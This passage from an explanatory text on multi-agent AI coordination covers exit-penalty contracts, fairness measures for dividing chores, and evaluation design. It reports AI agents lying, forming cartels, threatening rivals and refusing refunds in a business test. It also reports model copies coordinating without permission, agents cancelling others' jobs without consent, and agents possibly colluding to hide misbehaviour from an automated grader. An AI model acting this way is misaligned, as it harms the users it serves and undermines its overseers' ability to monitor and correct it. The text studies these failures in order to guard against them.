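Agents in many truces also repaired damage and asked for human help, so they can do both. The value of these steps is an inference, because Anthropic measured whether the agents settled but not whether their users ended up satisfied. The advice to stop first is also an inference, based on how much of the harm came from retaliation. No experiment has tested limits on what agents may concede. The argument for such limits comes from the tournament, where the agents had no limits.

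An agent that believes it is under attack may not stop by itself. *The Agents Called a Truce* therefore recommends a halt that the agents can't override, triggered by signs such as conflicting instructions or repeated overwriting. For example, software could freeze a file after two agents have each reversed the other's change twice, and then notify the agents' principals. The article also argues that a title gives an agent no real control, so an agent called the chief executive can't end a fight unless it can cancel work or revoke access. Removing the workers' administrative rights would also have kept them from locking one another out.

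### Agreeing in advance on the price of leaving

Sometimes an agent's existing promise conflicts with a better use of its time. A binding contract forces the agent to continue, however much circumstances have changed. Nobody can foresee every possible event, so a contract can't specify what happens in each one. *Leveled commitment contracts and strategic breach* (Sandholm and Lesser, 2001) proposes letting either side leave by paying the other an agreed penalty.

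Suppose the shop wants an outside contractor's agent to check its email addresses. The work costs the contractor \$6. The contractor has a 50% chance of soon receiving another offer with a profit of \$12, and it can't do both jobs. The shop can hire someone else today for \$11, but finding a replacement later would cost \$13.

With no contract, the contractor expects to earn \$6 on average. It would sign a binding contract only for at least \$12, which would also leave it a profit of \$6. The shop won't pay more than \$11, so they can't agree on a binding contract. A contract with a price of \$10 and an exit penalty of \$3 solves this.

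| | Other offer arrives | No other offer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor's profit without a contract | \$12 | \$0 | \$6.00 |
| Contractor's profit with a binding contract at \$11 | \$5 | \$5 | \$5.00 |
| Contractor's profit with an exit penalty | 12 − 3 = \$9 | 10 − 6 = \$4 | \$6.50 |
| Shop's bill if it hires someone else today | \$11 | \$11 | \$11.00 |
| Shop's bill with an exit penalty | 13 − 3 = \$10 | \$10 | \$10.00 |

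Both sides gain. Sandholm and Lesser's *Advantages of a Leveled Commitment Contracting Protocol* shows more generally that exit penalties can make a deal individually rational when no binding contract would be. The \$3 penalty also equals the shop's loss if the contractor leaves, since the replacement costs \$13 instead of \$10. The contractor leaves only for an offer worth more than \$7, because it gives up \$4 in profit and pays the \$3 penalty. With no penalty, it would leave for an offer worth \$5, gaining \$1 and costing the shop \$3.

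Agents can still behave strategically, because an agent that waits may collect the penalty instead of paying it. Suppose the contractor must decide first, has another offer worth \$8, and thinks there is a 30% chance that the shop will cancel if the contractor stays. Leaving brings 8 − 3 = \$5. Waiting brings 0.3 × (8 + 3) + 0.7 × 4 = \$6.10 on average, as long as the other offer stays open. So the contractor stays, although leaving would have raised the two sides' combined gain. With these odds, it leaves only for an offer above about \$9.57.

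Sandholm and Lesser find that contracts with exit penalties are still better than binding contracts when agents manipulate their decisions in this way. *Algorithms for Optimizing Leveled Commitment Contracts* shows how to calculate how large an offer each side will wait for, given the contract price and the penalties.

An exit penalty also partly settles the question of authority, because the other side agreed in advance to what it will receive if the agent leaves. It works less well for the agents in a shared workspace, where someone must be able to estimate the damage and collect the payment. The penalty would also have to rise as a deadline approaches, because a replacement becomes harder to find.

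### Training against one failure can worsen another

Developers could try to train agents to handle these conflicts better, but Anderson, writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues that training to reduce one problem, whether conflict, collusion or miscoordination, can make another worse. For example, an agent that never yields is harder to recruit into a harmful plan but more likely to come into conflict with other agents.

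Anderson describes how several kinds of training can cause problems. Training agents to work under an orchestrator may make them too deferential. It also rewards short messages, which people may find harder to understand and monitor. If developers instead reward each agent for its share of a group's result, agents may claim credit for others' work or hide their own so that others can't take credit for it.

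In Vending Bench Arena, a test in which agents run rival businesses, Claude models lied, formed cartels, threatened competitors and refused refunds. Anthropic attributed this to training for business tasks and for resisting hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8.

Mythos 5 illustrates the tension because it almost always reached a truce but also coordinated without permission elsewhere. Anderson cites a report by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, that copies of Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate with other agents across separate test runs. This doesn't prove that one kind of training caused both results.

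The trade-off may not apply to every skill. Anthropic warns that making agents more sceptical would help them resist liars but could also lead them to dismiss a lone colleague who has the decisive fact. But Mythos 5 did best both at resisting the lying scout and at using facts that only one member of a group had. A model can apparently learn when to trust, rather than becoming more or less trusting of everyone.

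Anderson doubts that developers can fix the remaining problems by having another language model penalise bad behaviour during training. If that behaviour still earns a high reward, agents have a reason to do it more subtly, or to collude in hiding it from the model that grades them.

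## Judging the result: efficiency, fairness and harm

When Anthropic's three rewriting agents agreed on a tournament, they stopped fighting, but two of the three users didn't get the program they had asked for. Whether this counts as a success depends on whether the assessor counts truces or satisfied users, so it is best to choose the measures before looking at the results.

### Value achieved

Suppose allocation $A$ gives user $i$ finished work worth $v_i(A)$, and $A^*$ is the most valuable allocation possible within the limits on time and resources. The *efficiency* of $A$ is

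$$E(A) = \frac{\sum_i v_i(A)}{\sum_i v_i(A^*)}.$$

If every task has to be done and only the costs differ, efficiency is the lowest possible total cost divided by the actual total. In the earlier cost table, announcing task 1 first led to a total of 9 when 6 was possible, so the efficiency was 67%.

Judging how well agents divided the work requires deciding what each job is worth. For the shared-budget experiment, Paliskara and colleagues chose the values based on the priorities in the users' requests, and didn't show them to the agents. To check whether the result depended on these values, they rescored the runs with 1,000 random sets of values that kept the same order of priority. For each model, the number of scenarios that the coordinator won almost always stayed within two of the original count. The check requires no new runs, so any assessor can make it.

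### The price of anarchy

Efficiency describes one result, while the *price of anarchy* describes a set of rules. Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou proposed it in 1999. It compares the best possible result with the worst *equilibrium*, an outcome in which no agent gains by changing only its own behaviour:

$$\text{PoA} = \frac{\text{total value of the best allocation}}{\text{total value of the worst equilibrium}}.$$

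In the congestion example, all ten agents use the machine and produce 1.0 in total, although five would produce 3.0, so the price of anarchy is 3. The flat fee of 0.6 with refunds lowers it to 1, because the agents then settle only when exactly five use the machine.

Adding a second machine also lowers the price of anarchy to 1, since the only equilibrium is an even split. The measure leaves out the case where copies of one model all crowd onto the same machine, because that isn't an equilibrium. A low price of anarchy therefore shows that selfish agents have no reason to stay with a bad result, but real agents may still not reach the good one.

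### Communication, interference and harm

The *communication overhead* of a team is the extra effort it needs compared with one agent doing the same tasks. If $K$ is the number of tokens used,

$$O = \frac{K_{\text{team}} - K_{\text{single}}}{K_{\text{single}}}.$$

It is worth reporting tokens per finished task as well, because a team that gives up early has a low overhead.

For interference, an assessor can measure what each user loses to all the other agents together, which avoids the problem with pairwise figures:

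$$I_i = v_i(\text{alone}) - v_i(\text{together}).$$

In the overnight scenario, Nadia, Viktor, Omar and Rosa could each finish all their jobs if the others were absent. With all four present, the plan described earlier runs all of Nadia's jobs, five of Viktor's, and none of Omar's or Rosa's. Some interference is unavoidable when the budget is too small, so only interference beyond that in the best plan counts against the agents. Paliskara and colleagues' single-user control gives one user all 92 jobs, so it shows the effect of having several users rather than how much they interfere with one another.

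Harm to outsiders needs its own measure. Let $V_o$ be how well outsider $o$ fares, and $w_o$ the weight that the assessor gives to that outsider:

$$H = \sum_o w_o \max\big(0,\; V_o(\text{baseline}) - V_o(\text{result})\big).$$

The maximum prevents one outsider's gain from cancelling another's loss. As with penalties for side effects, the answer depends on the baseline.

### Fair shares of a burden

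Researchers on fair division call unwelcome tasks *chores*. Suppose $n$ agents divide a set of tasks $M$, and agent $i$ receives $X_i$. Let $c_i(S)$ be the cost to agent $i$ of a set of tasks $S$. Each agent's own costs determine whether its share is fair.

- An allocation is *proportional* if no agent bears more than its share of what it would cost that agent to do everything: $c_i(X_i) \le c_i(M)/n$.
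- It is *envy-free* if no agent would prefer another's tasks: $c_i(X_i) \le c_i(X_j)$ for every $j$.
- It is *envy-free up to one task*, or EF1, if any agent's envy would disappear if it could drop one of its own tasks.
- It meets the *maximin share* if no agent does worse than it could ensure by dividing the tasks into $n$ piles and then receiving the worst pile. In symbols, $c_i(X_i) \le \mu_i$, where

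$$\mu_i = \min_{(P_1,\dots,P_n)} \max_k c_i(P_k).$$

If the cost of a set of tasks is the sum of the individual tasks' costs, every envy-free allocation is proportional, and every proportional allocation satisfies the maximin share guarantee.

### Four tasks and two agents

In a *round robin*, the agents take turns, each choosing the remaining task that takes it the least work. Suppose the shop's newsletter and billing agents have to divide four extra tasks, with work measured in hours.

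| Task | Newsletter agent | Billing agent |
|---|---|---|
| File the receipts | 3 | 1 |
| Match payments to orders | 6 | 2 |
| Update the prices | 4 | 3 |
| Translate the returns policy | 5 | 8 |
| All four | 18 | 14 |

If the newsletter agent goes first, it takes the receipts. The billing agent then takes the payments, the newsletter agent takes the prices, and the billing agent is left with the translation.

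The proportional share is 9 hours for the newsletter agent and 7 hours for the billing agent. The newsletter agent's maximin share is also 9 hours, because it can split the tasks into two piles of 9 hours each. The billing agent's maximin share is 8 hours, because one pile must contain the translation.

| | Newsletter agent first | Billing agent first |
|---|---|---|
| Newsletter agent's work | receipts and prices, 7 hours | prices and translation, 9 hours |
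| Billing agent's work | payments and translation, 10 hours | receipts and payments, 3 hours |
| Proportional | no, since 10 is more than 7 | yes |
| Envy-free | no, the other's tasks would take the billing agent 4 hours | yes |
| EF1 | yes, without the translation it has 2 hours | yes |
| Maximin share | no, since 10 is more than 8 | yes |
| Pareto optimal | no | yes |
| Total | 17 hours | 12 hours |

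When the newsletter agent goes first, the result meets only EF1. Both agents would be better off if the newsletter agent did only the translation, taking 5 hours, and the billing agent did the rest, taking 6. That allocation meets every criterion and has the lowest possible total, 11 hours.

A round robin always satisfies EF1 if the agents choose honestly and the burden of a set of tasks is the sum of the tasks' individual burdens. Each task an agent chose before its last was no more burdensome to it than the task that any given rival chose next. Without its last task, the agent would therefore find its own load no heavier than that rival's. But EF1 alone is a weak requirement. *Fair and Efficient Allocations of Chores under Bivalued Preferences* (2021) gives an example in which two agents each get the chore that suits the other. This satisfies EF1 because each agent has only one chore, and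 dropping it leaves none.

### When a fair allocation exists

An assessor shouldn't blame a mechanism for missing a standard that no allocation could meet. For example, when one of two agents must do a single task, no allocation is proportional or envy-free. It is harder to determine whether weaker criteria can always be met. Researchers have answered several of the main questions since 2025, all for cases where an agent's total burden is the sum of the burdens of its individual tasks.

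*Existence of Fair and Efficient Allocation of Indivisible Chores* (Mahara, 2025) proves that indivisible chores can always be divided in a way that is both EF1 and Pareto optimal. The proof gives a fast method for finding such a division only when the number of agents is fixed, and nobody has found one for the general case.

A stricter standard is *envy-free up to any task*, or EFX, under which an agent's envy must disappear whichever task it drops, even the cheapest. He and Tao (2026), in *EFX for Additive Chores*, showed that with four or more agents, this can be impossible. Their example has 13 tasks:

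| | 3 large tasks | 5 tasks of type B | 5 tasks of type C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of each to agents 1 and 2 | 20 | 1 | 7 |
| Cost of each to agents 3 and 4 | 20 | 7 | 1 |

The first step is to show that no agent can take two large tasks, so one agent, say agent 1, has none. The others would envy agent 1 too much unless its small tasks cost at least 20 by everyone's reckoning, which requires at least three of each type. These tasks cost agent 1 at least 24, or 23 after it drops a cheap one. Every other agent's tasks must therefore cost at least 23 by agent 1's reckoning. But at most two type C tasks remain for the other three agents, so one of them has none. That agent has one large task and at most two of type B, which cost at most 22 by agent 1's reckoning, less than the required 23.

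In a 2-EFX allocation, an approximate version of EFX, each agent's cost after dropping any one task is at most twice what it would be with another agent's tasks. *Existence of 2-EFX Allocations of Chores* (Garg and Murhekar, 2025) proves that such an allocation always exists. *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Constant-Factor EFX Allocations of Chores* (Murhekar, 2026) gives a fast method for finding an approximate EFX allocation, with a guaranteed factor just above 3 instead of 2.

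It can also be impossible to keep everyone within their maximin share, even with three agents. For any number of agents, some allocation gives no one more than 13/11 of their maximin share, or about 18% over it. Ezra and Garbuz (2026), in *Improved Impossibility Bounds for Maximin Share Allocations*, found a case with four agents and eleven chores in which someone always exceeds their share by at least 1/30, so no general guarantee can be better than 31/30.

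Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved in *(1-ε)-MMS Allocations* that the unavoidable excess shrinks towards zero as the number of agents grows. Their method can work by asking agents only which of two sets of tasks they prefer, which would suit agents that can't put a number on how burdensome a task is. But it isn't practical for a small team, because the theorem covers only sufficiently large groups, and for ten agents and a 10% tolerance, the main term in the bound on the number of questions is 10¹⁴.

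These criteria also assume that the agents share responsibility for all the tasks, but Ruth and Sam each began with their own. An equal division of their 90 minutes of driving would save Ruth 5 minutes and Sam 45, although only Sam has a child at the east school. When each agent starts with its own tasks, the conflict deal is a better starting point for judging fairness.

### The Jain index

The *Jain index* summarises how evenly a group shares its results. If user $i$ achieves a fraction $x_i$ of what it wanted,

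$$J = \frac{\left(\sum_i x_i\right)^2}{n \sum_i x_i^2}.$$

Jain's fairness index is 1 when all the outcomes are equal and $1/n$ when one of $n$ users gets everything. For outcomes of 1, 1, 0.5 and 0, it is 2.5² / (4 × 2.25) ≈ 0.69.

That number doesn't show that one user got nothing, or which user it was. Outcomes of 1, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.25 have a lower index, about 0.64, although everyone gets something. If everyone gets 0.1, the index is a perfect 1. If everyone gets zero, the index is undefined, and Paliskara and colleagues leave such runs out of their comparison.

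A low index may also be the right result. In the overnight scenario, later experiments add less than earlier ones, so five of Viktor's ten are worth 81.5% of the full set by Paliskara and colleagues' values. If Nadia gets 1, Viktor 0.815, and Omar and Rosa nothing, the index is 0.49, but Omar and Rosa had said that their jobs could wait. It helps to print every user's outcome beside the index and compare the index with the best plan's, as Paliskara and colleagues do.

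### Designing a fair test

A team that finishes 60% of the work may be doing well or badly. Several comparisons help to find out.

| Comparison | What the difference shows |
|---|---|
| One user with all the jobs, and a coordinator serving several users | the effect of having several users |
| A coordinator and a peer team | the effect of dividing the decisions among agents |
| A peer team and a silent team | the effect of messages |

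The arrangements being compared should all get equally good instructions. In the shared-budget experiment, the team lead beat the coordinator, but the lead also had clearer instructions about priorities.

Single agents and teams should also get the same computing budget when they are compared. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave single agents and five kinds of team equal numbers of *thinking tokens*, which a model uses to reason before it answers. The questions required combining several facts. With 500 tokens, single agents averaged 39.0% and the best kind of team, in which agents debated, averaged 38.0%. With only 100 tokens, too few for useful reasoning, the figures were 29.0% and 37.0%.

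One theoretical argument is that a team's messages can't contain more information about the answer than the context a single agent would have, because the messages come from that context. If $Y$ is the answer, $C$ the context and $M$ the messages, then $I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M)$, where $I$ measures shared information. The argument assumes that one agent can make good use of everything in the context, which is harder when the context is long or cluttered.

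Comparisons between teams and single agents can be misleading even when their token budgets are equal. On one of the two tests, with a budget of 500 tokens, two kinds of team running on Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 66% and the single agent scored 60%. But the visible reasoning of single agents running on Gemini models fell well short of the requested budget, and teams produced more of it by making several calls. Assessors should therefore compare the tokens agents use as well as their budgets. Paliskara and colleagues set no token budget for their agents, so their comparisons don't show which arrangement does best with equal computing.

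Repeated runs matter because results vary by chance. If an arrangement succeeds in 10 of 20 runs, a 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is roughly 30% to 70%. If an assessor tries a remedy only on failed runs, some of those runs should also be repeated without it as a control. In one experiment, almost half of the failed dinner orders succeeded when repeated with no change. Repeated runs use many tokens, however. Running 74 of Paliskara and colleagues' scenarios once each with a peer team of Opus 5 agents takes about 3.4 billion tokens.

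### Unfamiliar partners

Agents that work well with copies of themselves may depend on habits that other agents don't share. The high scores in Liang and Xu's bargaining experiment, for example, came from models negotiating with their own copies.

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest designed to test cooperation with strangers. The contest used Concordia, a program that simulates social situations in text. In its five settings, characters haggled over fruit, chose a pub, decided whether to go on strike, negotiated an alliance between villages or played games on a reality show.

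The 25 competing teams all used the same model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and wrote only the code around it, so nobody could win by paying for a stronger one. They practised on public scenarios, and the organisers then tested their agents on 14 new ones with unfamiliar partners. Copies of the tested agent formed the majority in *resident* runs, while in *visitor* runs the agent was in the minority and had to adapt to the others' customs. The organisers included some uncooperative partners to check that agents didn't let others exploit them. The best agents then played with one another.

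The average score was 0.426, where 0 is the lowest possible result in each scenario and 1 is the highest. Only five agents did significantly better than a baseline agent. Scores were lower when a scenario called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Each of these reduced the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points.

Gemma 2 is small and old, and it sometimes failed to produce a relevant answer, so the score is weak evidence about current agents. The design is still useful because it includes new scenarios. Several contestants reported much higher scores on the practice scenarios than on the new ones, which suggests that they had tuned their agents to familiar situations.

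### Checking automated judges

Program logs can show whether a job finished, but not always whether its owner agreed to stop it. Researchers often use a language model to judge such questions, and the definitions they give it affect the count. In Paliskara and colleagues' experiment, the language model classified each cancellation in one of four ways: the owner agreed beforehand, the owner learned of it only afterwards, the owner neither agreed nor was told, or the record was unclear. Only the third kind counted as a takeover, so agents may have overruled their peers more often than the published rates suggest.

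The researchers used several checks when judging whether claims about people were invented. In one request, the judge had to quote each suspect claim exactly, and a program confirmed that the quotation was in the transcript. In another, the judge had to look for evidence supporting the claim and reject the accusation if in doubt. These checks reduce false accusations, but the same model handled both requests and could repeat its own mistakes.

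A sample labelled by people shows how much a judge's errors matter. Suppose the judge catches a share $s$ of real cases and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the others. If it flags a share $q$ of all runs, the true rate is approximately

$$p = \frac{q - f}{s - f}.$$

With $s = 0.8$ and $f = 0.1$, a judge that flags 15% of runs implies a true rate of only about 7%.

### When the measures disagree

Suppose Lena and Marc share 10 million tokens. Lena's job needs 8 million and is worth 12. Marc's needs 4 million, is worth 5, and has already started. If Marc's job finishes, there won't be enough left for Lena's. Lena's agent can cancel Marc's job after it has used 1 million tokens, with or without asking him.

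| | Marc's job finishes | Lena's agent cancels it without asking | Marc agrees to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total value today | 5 | 12 | 12 |
| Efficiency | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Jain index | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Value Lena loses to Marc's presence | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Value Marc loses to Lena's presence | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Cancellations without consent | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Cancelling the job more than doubles the total but doesn't change the Jain index. The last two columns differ only in the count of cancellations without consent. No measure of the final allocation can distinguish them, because Lena's agent wronged Marc in how it reached that allocation. He might have had a deadline that nobody else knew about. The takeovers in the shared-budget experiment pose the same problem.

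No formula determines how much value would justify overruling Marc. It is safer to require consent and compare efficiency only among results that meet that requirement.

### Questions for an assessor

1. Who decided what each job was worth, and would other values in the same order change the verdict?
2. What would each principal have had if its agent had worked alone, or if the agents had failed to agree?
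3. Which principal did worst, and was a fairer allocation possible?
4. Did any agent cancel or change another's work without prior consent?
5. Who outside the agreement relied on something that the agents changed?
6. Would one agent with the same information, instructions and tokens have done better?
7. How many runs were there, how many did the researchers leave out, and did the agents face unfamiliar partners?
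8. Which figures depend on an automated judge, and how often did people agree with it?
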